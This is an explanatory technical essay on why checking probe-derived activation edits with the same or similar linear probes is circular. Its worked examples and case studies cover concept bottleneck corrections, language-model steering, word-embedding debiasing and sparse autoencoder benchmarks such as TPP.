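# Circularity in checking probe-derived activation edits with linear probes

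## What is a probe-derived edit, and what would make it specific?

A probe-derived edit is a change to a neural network's internal numbers while it runs, where a small classifier, the linear probe, determines which numbers change and by how much. Researchers make such edits mainly to correct a network or to learn how it works. To correct an X-ray classifier, for example, a doctor enters a finding it missed, and the diagnosis changes accordingly. To learn how a network works, researchers alter what it encodes about one thing and see whether its output changes to match. Either way, the edit should change only one thing. Researchers often test for this with linear probes trained on the same internal numbers, so the same probe can be used both to make the edit and to check it.

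*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Suppose a network names the species in such photographs. In one picture, the evening light makes a black-winged bird look brown, and the network picks a brown-winged species. A user wants to correct "brown wings" from yes to no without changing beak length, which the network got right.

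### Activations, probes and edits

Each layer of the network turns the picture into a new list of numbers. The list at one chosen layer, for one photograph, is the *activation*, z. (A language model has one activation per layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.) The later layers form the *downstream network*, which turns z into a probability for each species. The network learned from species names alone, with no part of z reserved for wing colour, so whatever it encodes about wings may be spread over the whole list.

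A *linear probe* scores a concept with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers:

s = w·z + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. A researcher collects activations for photographs with known wing colour and fits w and b so that s is high for brown wings and low for the rest. A standard function then converts s into a probability, which is one half when s = 0. Either the score or the probability is called the *probe reading*. "Long beak" has its own probe, with different weights on the same z.

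An *edit* replaces the activation z with a new activation z′, and the downstream network then computes as usual. The photograph and the network's weights stay the same. "Brown wings" is the *target concept*, and "long beak" is a *non-target concept*, which the edit should leave unchanged. *Specificity* is the degree to which an edit changes only the target concept. *Collateral damage* is unintended change to non-target concepts or to outputs that depend on them.

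The concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues has a layer with exactly one number per concept, and everything downstream depends only on those numbers. This design gives edits a kind of specificity, because a user can overwrite the number for wing colour without changing the number for beak length. Koh and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation if information from the picture can also reach the output without passing through the concepts. In an ordinary network, all the information reaches the output this way, because there is no concept layer. Probes can find concepts after training, but less accurately. On the bird data, linear probes on a standard network got about 9 per cent of the attributes wrong, against about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

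### Editing by optimisation

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-step method for correcting concepts in an ordinary trained network.

1. Train a probe on a small set of photographs with concept labels. The network's own training data needs no such labels. The probe gives a reading for every concept at once, and q(z) stands for the list of readings.
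2. Find a new activation whose readings match the user's corrections and which lies close to the old activation. The user's wishes form a list c′ of concept values, and an optimiser searches for the z′ that minimises

   λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The concept loss L is large when the readings at z′ differ from c′. The distance d is Euclidean in the main experiments, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.
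3. Run the remaining layers on z′ and take the new output.

The list c′ encodes the instruction to leave beak length alone. In the experiments, it starts as a copy of the probe's readings, and true values replace those readings only for the concepts being corrected. For the bird, c′ has 0 for brown wings and, if the probe read 0.8 for long beak, still 0.8 for long beak. Any z′ that moves the beak reading away from 0.8 incurs a penalty. The edit therefore preserves beak length only as measured by the *editing probe* (the probe that defines the edit). If the same probe later serves as the *checking probe*, whose readings are used to evaluate the edit, the result of the check is largely settled before the downstream network runs.

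Consider a toy case with a single concept, where the activation is z = (2, 1) and the probe for brown wings has w = (3, 4) and b = 0. The score is 10, which gives a probability very close to 1. The score falls fastest when the activation moves directly against w, and since w has length 5, each unit of distance lowers the score by 5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a small step in that direction reduces the λ-weighted loss by 5λp per unit of distance, where p is the current probability, and increases the distance penalty by 1 per unit. The optimiser stops where the two are equal, at p = 1/(5λ). For λ = 0.8 that means p = 0.25, so the edit changes the probe's prediction from brown wings, with probability near 1, to not brown wings, with probability 0.75. Doubling λ lowers p to 0.125. At λ = 0.2 the reduction in loss is always smaller than the increase in the distance penalty, so the activation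 doesn't move.

Laguna and colleagues used λ = 0.8 without tuning it. Across values from 0.2 to 3.2, on synthetic data and on animal photographs, they found that larger λ made corrections more effective. A larger λ also moves activations outside their usual range. In a plot of the synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals at λ = 0.2, but at 0.4 many already lay outside the region the originals occupy. The downstream network was not trained on such activations, so there is no guarantee that it will process the beak sensibly, whatever the beak probe's output.

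### Would the intervenability score notice damage?

To measure how well such corrections work, Laguna and colleagues defined *intervenability*. It is the average drop in the network's prediction loss when an edit replaces z with z′:

average of [ loss of the original prediction − loss of the prediction from z′ ]

The loss here is measured on the final answer, in this case the species. The score was favourable on the bird photographs even for a network without special fine-tuning, but on chest X-rays corrections did not help the untuned network. One explanation Laguna and colleagues offer is that its predictions may not rely strongly on the attributes being corrected.

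The formula has no term for beak length, so damage to beak length affects the loss only through the species prediction, where it is mixed with the benefit of the correction. If an edit raises the probability of the true species from 20 to 60 per cent, the loss falls by ln 3, about 1.10, which looks like a success. An edit that left beak length unchanged might have raised the probability to 75 per cent, reducing the loss by about 1.32. The difference of 0.22 is collateral damage, but nobody can detect it without the cleaner edit for comparison. Damage can even lower the loss further, if the accidental change in beak length favours the right species.

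The score works as a measure of whether corrections are useful, but it doesn't test specificity, so a high value is no evidence that an edit is specific. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, still scores interventions by how much they improve expected performance.

### Other edits from the same weights

Most other methods compute z′ directly from w, without an optimiser. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) divides these methods by purpose into removal edits, which are meant to erase a concept from the activation, and counterfactual edits, which are meant to change the concept's value.

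The simplest probe-derived edit adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activation, z′ = z + αw. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this edit to try to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful, applying it to the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). They note that adding the probe's weights amounts to one gradient step towards a higher "truthful" reading. The edit raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent. Shifting activations along the line between the average true and average false activation raised it to 42.3 per cent, and they adopted that method instead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a more precise additive edit, which finds the smallest shift in the activation that changes the probe readings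 by exactly a chosen amount.

Projection removes the concept's direction from the activation. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), this means multiplying the activation by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. Afterwards w·z′ is zero, so the probe gives the same reading for every photograph. A single projection is rarely enough, because a newly trained classifier can often still recover the concept from the edited activations. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the projection with new classifiers. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also uses projection, to find which concept directions matter when an image classifier distinguishes a beagle from an English foxhound.

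A third method moves the activation across the probe's decision boundary, the surface where s = 0. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reflect the activation across this boundary to change whether the language model BERT encodes a word as inside or outside a relative clause. They do this with eight mutually orthogonal probe directions at once, and with a factor of 4 that pushes the activation well beyond its mirror image.

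Applied to the toy activation, the methods compare as follows.

| Edit | New activation | Score for "brown wings" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 10 |
| Add −0.2 times w | (1.4, 0.2) | 5 |
| Project out w | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Optimise with λ = 0.8 | (0.67, −0.78) | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | (−0.4, −2.2) | −10 |

All of these activations lie on one straight line, in the direction of w. With a single probe the methods differ only in how far they go, so a bad direction is bad for all of them. (With several concepts in the loss, the optimiser can leave that line, since it must also hold the other readings in place.)

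### Two meanings of "nothing else changed"

Someone has to choose which non-target concepts to check before anyone can judge specificity. In the bird data, all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so the correlation between wing colour and beak length depends on how the 200 species combine them. A user who treats the wings as a clue to the species might want a correction to the wings to shift the beak as well. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that deliberately update correlated concepts after one is corrected. The user in the running example has looked at the beak and wants it left unchanged, so here any shift in it counts as damage.

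Even if we agree on the list, "leave alone" is ambiguous. Ravfogel and colleagues aim for "leaving intact all other aspects of the original representation". On that reading, an edit is specific if the activation still encodes beak length as it did before. One can check this on z′ without running another layer, and probes are the natural tool for it. Canby and colleagues, for instance, score selectivity by passing edited activations to separate probes instead of back into the model.

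The other reading concerns outputs. The network should keep doing whatever it does on the basis of beak length. The correction is supposed to change the bird classifier's species prediction, so one workable test compares two species with the same wing colour but different beaks. A correction to the wings may make both species more or less likely, but it should leave the odds between them roughly unchanged. For language models, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls an edit's effect on the behaviour it targets the self-effect. It calls the effects on other behaviours cross-effects, and these are the side effects.

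The two meanings differ because networks don't use exactly the information that a probe can read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects and then swapped activations between pictures, one image patch at a time. In the middle layers, moving an object's activation from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate on those patches, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues found that every layer of BERT encoded the boundaries of relative clauses, but only the middle layers used them in the way English grammar requires.

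This gap also affects probe-derived edits. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, a probe trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) read the target accurately even on held-out data, yet edits along its directions had almost no effect on the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and editing in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for editing were closer to the difference between class averages than the best direction for reading was. These experiments concern the concept that the researchers meant to read or change. The gap probably also exists for concepts they meant to leave alone, since the downstream network has no information about which concepts they meant to change.

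Which meaning matters depends on what the edit is for. A researcher who wants to show that a network uses relative clauses needs the first, because an edit that also altered other encoded features would undermine the inference. Most users need the second. Someone correcting the bird classifier wants the right species and doesn't care whether beak length can still be decoded at some middle layer. A probe reading of z′ cannot by itself show whether the edit produces the right species, because the reading depends only on z′ and the probe's weights and would be the same if the downstream network were replaced.

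## Why can the editing probe not find fault with its own edit?

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so an edit changes its reading by an amount that depends only on the edit and the probe's weights. Write the edit as z′ = z + a·d, where d is a direction and a sets how far the activation moves along it. A probe for a second concept, B, gives the old activation the score w_B·z + b_B and the new one the score w_B·z + a(w_B·d) + b_B. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

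change in B's score = a(w_B·d)

The downstream network does not appear in this formula. Anyone who has the weights and the edit can calculate the change before the later layers run, and those layers cannot alter it. If the reading is a probability, its change also depends on the starting score, which is known in advance too.

The formula covers all the edits described so far. For a projection or a reflection, a depends on the activation, but it can still be computed from z and the probe's weights alone. But a(w_B·d) doesn't determine the result of a probe at a later layer, or at a later token of a language model, because the network computes that probe's input from the edited activation.

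Readings of the target concept are just as predictable. *DIAL* (2026), a method for steering language models, uses the smallest edit that raises a classifier's score to a threshold. This edit is a step along the classifier's weights, with its length set by the shortfall in the score. Measuring the score afterwards is a useful check that the code applied the edit correctly, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) evaluates the score and the behaviour separately. One diagnostic measures how closely each method hits the requested score, and the spread is near zero for methods that solve for that score at every token. The main experiments compare the text the models then generate.

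### Holding a second concept fixed

If a(w_B·d) isn't zero, an obvious remedy is to look for an edit δ that raises A's score by s and leaves B's unchanged. If the two lists of weights are the rows of a matrix W, then Wδ gives the changes in both scores, so the edit must satisfy Wδ = (s, 0). An activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates and there are only two conditions, so infinitely many edits qualify, and the natural choice is the shortest.

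Any qualifying edit splits into a part made up of multiples of w_A and w_B and a part at right angles to both. The part at right angles changes neither score and only adds length, so the shortest edit has none of it. That edit therefore has the form δ = Wᵀc, where c is a pair of numbers. Putting this into the condition gives WWᵀc = (s, 0), and solving for c gives

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(s, 0)

The inverse exists as long as w_A and w_B don't lie along the same line. Multiplying δ by W gives (s, 0), so B's score changes by exactly zero. Because δ was calculated to meet that condition, a checking probe with the same weights as B will always measure zero change.

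Making the probes orthogonal also keeps an edit to one concept from changing the other probe's reading. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) penalises overlap between the concept directions of an image classifier before using them to insert or remove concepts. If an edit moves along w_A and the probe for B has weights w_B such that w_B·w_A = 0, B's reading stays the same without further correction.

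### A worked example

Go back to the black-winged bird, and let concept A be "black wings", which the user wants to raise. Concept B is "long beak". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the activation has only two coordinates and the probes have weights

w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8)

The downstream network has an output that depends on the beak, such as the score that separates two black-winged species with different beaks. We call this the B-output and assume that it depends only on the second coordinate, with weights (0, 1). The beak probe also puts weight on the first coordinate. Real probes differ from downstream outputs in this way too, partly because training rewards any direction that predicts the label, including directions that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found to have little effect downstream.

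The plain edit moves along w_A by 2, so δ = (2, 0). The wing score rises by 2 and the beak score by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The B-output stays the same because the second coordinate hasn't changed. This is a *false alarm*, meaning that the checking probe's score for a non-target concept changes but the outputs that depend on that concept don't.

A careful user sees the 1.2 and asks for an edit that holds the beak probe fixed. The matrix WWᵀ contains the inner products of the weight lists:

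WWᵀ = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]

(WWᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/0.64) × [1, −0.6; −0.6, 1]

Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives c = (3.125, −1.875), and so

δ = 3.125 × (1, 0) − 1.875 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

The beak score now changes by 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, while the B-output falls by 1.5. This is a *false all-clear*, in which the checking probe shows no change although outputs that depend on the concept have changed.

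| Edit | Wing probe | Beak probe | B-output | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +1.2 | 0 | False alarm |
| (2, −1.5) | +2 | 0 | −1.5 | False all-clear |

The first edit was harmless. The user replaced it with a harmful one because of the probe, so trusting the probe created the damage.

The damage grows with the slant. If the beak probe leans by an angle θ from the network's own direction towards w_A, a plain edit of size s sets off a false alarm of s·sin θ, and the corrected edit lowers the B-output by s·tan θ. The tangent is always larger than the sine, so in this setting the damage from the correction is larger than the false alarm. For s = 2, both are about 0.35 at a slant of 10 degrees, but at 60 degrees the alarm is 1.7 and the damage is 3.5. The slant in the worked example is about 37 degrees.

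If the downstream network's B-output instead had weights (0.6, 0.8), the same as the probe's, the plain edit would raise this output by 1.2 and the corrected edit would leave it unchanged. The probe readings would then be correct for both edits, but they would be the same readings shown in the table for the original network.

The problem arises partly because "smallest" refers to distance in the activation. Other methods measure the size of an edit by its effect on the output. *FishBack* (2026) looks for the edit that produces a given change in the target concept while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible, using a local approximation of how predictions respond. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) derives an edit that best preserves the probabilities of off-target outputs. In the example, penalising changes to the B-output would favour (2, 0) over (2, −1.5).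 These calculations use information about the downstream network that W does not contain.

### When the constraint is soft

Laguna and colleagues' optimisation procedure penalises changes in the beak reading but does not forbid them. They tried choosing which concepts to correct at random and by favouring concepts whose probability is close to one half. With both methods, the target for an uncorrected concept is the probe's original reading, even if that reading was wrong. If the probe gave a short-beaked bird 0.8 for "long beak" and that concept is not corrected, the target remains 0.8.

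With cross-entropy loss, the slope of the penalty with respect to the beak score is the current reading minus 0.8. The slope is zero at the start and grows in magnitude as the reading drifts from 0.8, so the penalty allows some drift but counteracts further drift more strongly.

The two-coordinate example shows how this plays out. Make both weight lists five times as long, to (5, 0) and (3, 4), so that the readings respond to short edits. Start from an activation with a wing score of −5 and a beak reading of 0.80, and ask for a wing reading of 1. If the loss adds the penalties for the two concepts, the minimum lies at these values:

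| Setting | Wing reading | Beak reading | Change in B-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.93 | −0.55 |
| λ = 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | −1.04 |

Raising λ from 0.8 to 3.2 cuts the drift in the beak reading from 0.13 to 0.04 but nearly doubles the damage. Only some of the extra damage comes from moving the wings further. For each unit of movement in the first coordinate, the B-output falls by 0.48 when λ is 0.8 and by 0.70 when λ is 3.2, approaching the 0.75 of the exact edit. A user who raised λ to reduce the drift in the beak reading would therefore increase the damage. The remaining drift is also misleading, because the reading moves towards a longer beak while the output moves towards a shorter one.

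### The same zero in a language model

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same formula for a different purpose in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They wanted a language model to answer questions about climate with more emphasis on one of four values, such as factual accuracy or social justice, without more emphasis on the other three. Each of the directions that gave their best results is the average difference between the model's activations under a prompt that gives it a persona and under a neutral prompt, not a set of probe weights. They call the inner product of two such directions geometric leakage. If it is 0.7, 70 per cent of a push along one direction shows up along the other.

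Pan and colleagues' correction brings this leakage to exactly zero for every value the user didn't ask for. This holds at any strength and, as they point out, doesn't depend on the text the model then generates. The result therefore can't be evidence about that text, which they tested separately. For each of 200 questions, a second language model compared the steered and unsteered answers and picked the one that emphasised a given value more. A score of 50 per cent means no difference from the unsteered answers.

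On Llama-3.2-3B, the leakage between these directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Yet with uncorrected steering the other values scored 49.4 per cent, so the judge found almost no spillover. The correction reduced the leakage to zero, but the other values then scored 42.9 per cent. As in the worked example, the text changed more on those values when the geometry showed no change.

Pan and colleagues reasonably count the drop in the other three values' scores as a success, because they measure the gap between the target value and the rest, which grew from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. But someone who wanted the other values left alone would prefer the uncorrected edit. Slanted directions may not explain the whole drop, because an answer of at most 256 tokens that focuses on one value has less room for the others. But the target's own score rose only from 55.2 to 56.8 per cent, so crowding out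 doesn't look like the full explanation either.

With another method of extracting directions, the error went the opposite way. Corrected steering towards social justice left the target at 49.5 per cent and raised the other values to 54.9 per cent, again with zero leakage.

### What can the editor and the judge share?

Researchers can train a second probe to check the edit, but it may share the first probe's weights, its training examples, or the correlations between concept labels in those examples. If both probes are linear, both will also miss anything that linear probes cannot detect.

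Let v be the checking probe's weights for B. After the edit that holds the editing probe fixed, the checking probe's score moves by v·δ. Since w_B·δ = 0, this is the same as

(v − w_B)·δ

The check can therefore detect only what the two probes disagree about. If their weights are identical, the result is always zero, even on new photographs, so the check needs a different probe.

If the two probes' weights are similar but not identical, the check is biased towards zero. Suppose the second beak probe has weights (0.5, 0.87), a slant of 30 degrees where the first had 37. The edit (2, −1.5) changes its score by −0.3. The sign is right, but the B-output fell by 1.5, so the check shows only a fifth of the damage. Many researchers would call a change of −0.3 negligible.

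Probes trained on the same examples have similar weights because they fit the same chance patterns in the sample. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives the weights of a least-squares probe as Σ⁺g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation's coordinates, Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a form of inverse that exists for every matrix), and g holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label. Two least-squares probes fitted to the same labelled examples therefore have the same weights, and other training methods tend to produce similar ones from the same data. With few examples, chance patterns can dominate the weights. Laguna and colleagues report effective corrections, after fine-tuning the network, with as little as 0.5 per cent of the usual probe data, which on their synthetic dataset is 50 examples for a 256-dimensional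 activation. In 256 dimensions, a linear boundary can perfectly separate almost any 50 points, whatever their labels. This source of bias shrinks as the sample grows, and training the two probes on separate samples makes their errors independent.

Correlated labels are a harder problem. If black-winged species in the dataset tend to have long beaks, wing colour helps to predict beak length, and a beak probe may use it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement and gives the example of a concept vector for "striped" that also encodes "red". More photographs of the same 200 species won't remove the correlation, and two probes trained on separate photographs can both learn it. Canby and colleagues trained the editing and checking probes on separate sets of sentences, and therefore also discarded sentences from the checking probes' set until the two grammatical properties under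 study were statistically independent. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data on purpose, since people who edit networks in practice often can't remove it.

The limits of linear probes usually bias the check, but for some edits they make its result certain, even when the checking probe and the editing probe have different weights. *LEACE* (2023) introduces an edit that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a concept, and illustrates it with a two-coordinate example. The first coordinate and the label are independently +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Before the edit, subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives the label exactly. The edit replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which leaves no information about the label.

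In this small case no classifier could recover the label, but in general the guarantee is narrower. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it covers only linear probes, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. A fresh linear probe trained on those same activations after the edit will predict no better than a constant guess, which the researcher could have known before training it. A probe may still beat chance on new data, and a nonlinear probe may also do so on the old data.

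The same limit affects concepts that the edit is meant to preserve. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires erasure to leave the activation's covariance with another label unchanged. Checking that covariance on the fitting data only confirms that the requirement was imposed, and the paper leaves open whether meeting it guarantees performance on the main task. A retrained linear probe can't show whether the requirement helped. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that, for a yes-or-no concept, linear models retrained without regularisation make identical predictions after erasure with or without this requirement. The downstream network is not retrained, so it may respond differently to the different activations that the two erasers produce.

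### Double dipping, and where the comparison stops

Brain imaging has had a similar problem. A scanner records activity at many thousands of small locations, called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to some condition before analysing them further. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn against "double dipping", or using the same data both to select and to test an effect that isn't independent of the selection. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 functional imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

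In one of their simulations, a brain region was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The region appeared significantly more active under A in 20 of 100 runs, when the threshold should have allowed about 5 false positives. In another test, they tried to tell from activity patterns which task a person was performing, and seemed to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy was just as high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they selected voxels with independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the real recordings.

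Probe-derived edits closely resemble circular analyses in one respect, which is that a fitting step shapes the object being tested. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish completely circular analyses, where the assumptions determine the result regardless of the data, from the more common kind, where the assumptions only distort it. Checking an edit with the weights that defined it is completely circular, while checking it with a second probe trained on the same examples is circular in the weaker sense. They also warn that choosing an orthogonal comparison for the test doesn't by itself make it independent of the selection. The same caution applies to orthogonal probes, though for a different reason.

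The comparison with double dipping fails because noise doesn't cause the slant in the worked example. Double dipping misleads because the selection picks up random fluctuations, and testing on fresh data reveals the error because the fluctuations don't recur. The slant would remain even with unlimited photographs and perfectly estimated weights, since the edit (2, −1.5) would still leave the beak probe's output unchanged and lower the B-output by 1.5.

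Fresh data also help less in a probe check than in the imaging example. There, a new scan measures the activity of the selected region, which is what the researcher wants to know. Most users of an edit care about the network's behaviour, and a probe reading is only a proxy for that, so a new probe just adds a second proxy.

Double dipping also tends to make effects look larger than they are, whereas an edit that holds a probe fixed tends to make an effect disappear. A researcher who has learned to distrust surprisingly large effects may not be suspicious when the measured effect is zero.

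Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a kind of circularity that fits better because it doesn't depend on noise. Some analyses present what researchers already know as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. The remedy is to build the known facts into a benchmark model and credit a finding only with what it adds to that model. For a linear probe at the edited layer, the benchmark is a(w_B·d). When the checking probe is the editing probe, the measured change equals the benchmark on every photograph.

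## Where has the same kind of probe both made and judged an edit?

An editing probe and a checking probe can share weights, training examples, the correlations between labels in those examples, and the limits of what a linear probe can detect. How much they share varies considerably across published work. Well-documented examples come from research on word embeddings, sparse autoencoders and language model steering.

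### Gender in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, or vector, which other language software takes as input. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word with vector z as its projection on a gender direction, z·(he − she). This works like a linear probe whose weights are the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", although nobody fitted those weights to labelled examples.

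Their method, Hard-Debiased, sets the gender projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse". It also makes these words equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, trains new embeddings instead. It concentrates gender in the last number of each word's vector, which users can drop, and pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector towards a right angle with the gender direction.

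Both methods greatly reduced the bias measured along the gender direction. Hard-Debiased was almost certain to pass this test because it sets almost the same quantity to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the edited vectors in three other ways. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, as ranked by the original projection, and clustered them into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a new nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they correlated each word's original bias with the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male or female.

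| Test | Hard-Debiased, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| New classifier's accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary embeddings trained on the same text. Guessing would score 50 per cent in the first two rows, so most of the gender information survived. The clustering result matters most for linear probes because the algorithm, like a linear probe, separates two groups with a flat boundary. Even a linear probe could therefore recover gender from the edited vectors if it used a different direction.

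So much remained because removing one direction can leave the similarity between two words almost unchanged. If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a projection of 0.2 on a gender direction of length 1, removing that direction lowers their inner product by only 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

These tests also have limits. The labels come from the original gender projection, and the clustering and classifier tests use the most extreme words, so gender may be harder to recover from less extreme ones. Gonen and Goldberg argue, plausibly, that a program for screening CVs could still learn to favour men from the remaining cues, but they tested only the embeddings, not any software that uses them.

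In the original evaluation, the edit and the check were both linear and used nearly the same weights. Both directions also came from differences between gendered words. Correlations between the labels of different concepts did not affect the result, because the evaluation tested only one concept.

Gender was the target of that edit, but the same reasoning applies to non-target concepts, because in both cases the probe detects only one of the directions that carry a concept. The beak probe in the earlier example missed a change for the same reason. Gonen and Goldberg make the general point that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

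The developers of both methods did check for collateral damage without using the gender direction, and found that the edited embeddings did as well as before on word-similarity tasks. That is better evidence than another projection would have been. But most pairs of words kept their old similarity because the edit changed so little, which is also why gender was so easy to recover.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

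A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives each direction a strength, which is zero for most of them, and its decoder adds up the directions, weighted by strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions. Researchers call the directions latents (here, *components*) and hope that each stands for one concept. If so, setting a component's strength to zero would edit only that concept.

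*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) to measure how close an autoencoder comes to this.

1. Take texts from several classes, such as short biographies of people in four professions, and train a linear probe for each class on the language model's activations.
2. For class i, rank the components by how much they help probe i, and set the top N to zero.
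3. Measure how much accuracy each probe loses on the altered activations.

Let A_j be the accuracy of probe j before the edit and A_ij its accuracy after the components chosen for class i are gone. In the version that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited in May 2026, the score is

TPP = average over i of [ (A_i − A_ii) − average over j ≠ i of (A_j − A_ij) ]

If removing the "nurse" components lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 95 to 65 per cent, and lowers the other probes' accuracy by 5 points on average, then "nurse" contributes 0.25. The 2024 paper gives a formula that uses maxima instead of averages.

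The first half of the formula is close to circular. If d is a component's direction and w_i holds the weights of probe i, the ranking in step 2 uses

(d·w_i) × (mean strength on class i − mean strength on the other texts)

Setting the component to zero lowers probe i's score by the component's strength times d·w_i. On the texts used for the ranking, removing the chosen components therefore narrows the gap between the average score of class i and that of the rest by exactly the sum of those components' ranking values. The ranking picks the components whose removal hurts probe i most, and TPP then gives a higher score for hurting probe i.

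The result of the second half, which concerns non-target concepts, is less predetermined. The ranking ignores the other probes, so they may lose a lot of accuracy or none. Their weights differ from those of probe i, but they are also linear and come from the same collection of texts. Their labels are also correlated, because each biography has exactly one profession. Nurses are negative examples for the professor probe, which may learn to give a low score to anything typical of nurses. Removing the "nurse" components could then make that probe less accurate even if the language model handles professors as before, and TPP would wrongly count the drop as collateral damage.

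A high score can't rule out a false all-clear either, because the downstream network never runs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark suite that popularised TPP, presents this as a practical advantage because the score can be computed from stored activations alone. The suite also includes RAVEL, which runs the model and scores its answers. The 2024 paper accurately describes TPP as a test of "causally isolating a single probe", but the effect is on a probe that the researchers added and the language model doesn't use.

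One result in the 2024 paper suggests that the ranking alone can produce a good score. On Gemma-2-2B, an untrained, randomly initialised autoencoder did relatively well on TPP when the test omitted an optional step in which a second language model discards irrelevant components. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) suggest that this was because the autoencoder had roughly 9,000 active components, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation. With so many random directions to choose from, some will line up with any probe's weights. Chanin later tested a random autoencoder with about as few active components as a trained one, and its TPP was close to zero. The effect therefore seems to require many active components.

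A related score, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), shares less between edit and check. It starts with a probe trained only on, say, male professors and female nurses, so the probe can rely on either gender or profession. Researchers then remove the components most associated with gender and test the probe on biographies in which the two vary independently:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

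In the best result on the small model Pythia-70M, such a probe's accuracy rose from 72 to 91 per cent on profession and fell from 77 to 52 per cent on gender. The test set is balanced, so a probe can't score well by exploiting the correlation between profession and gender. But SCR still measures a linear probe's accuracy at the edited layer, without running the downstream network.

### What the audit of TPP found

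Chanin tested TPP in three ways. The first was to score one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The second was to train four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B's activations for 1.5 billion tokens each and follow their scores during training. The third used synthetic activations, for which the correct dictionary is known.

| Components removed | Mean score | Variation between seeds | Trend during training | Correlation with true quality |
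|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 23% | Falls | – |
| 100 | 0.157 | 14% | Falls | +0.46 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | Falls | +0.60 |

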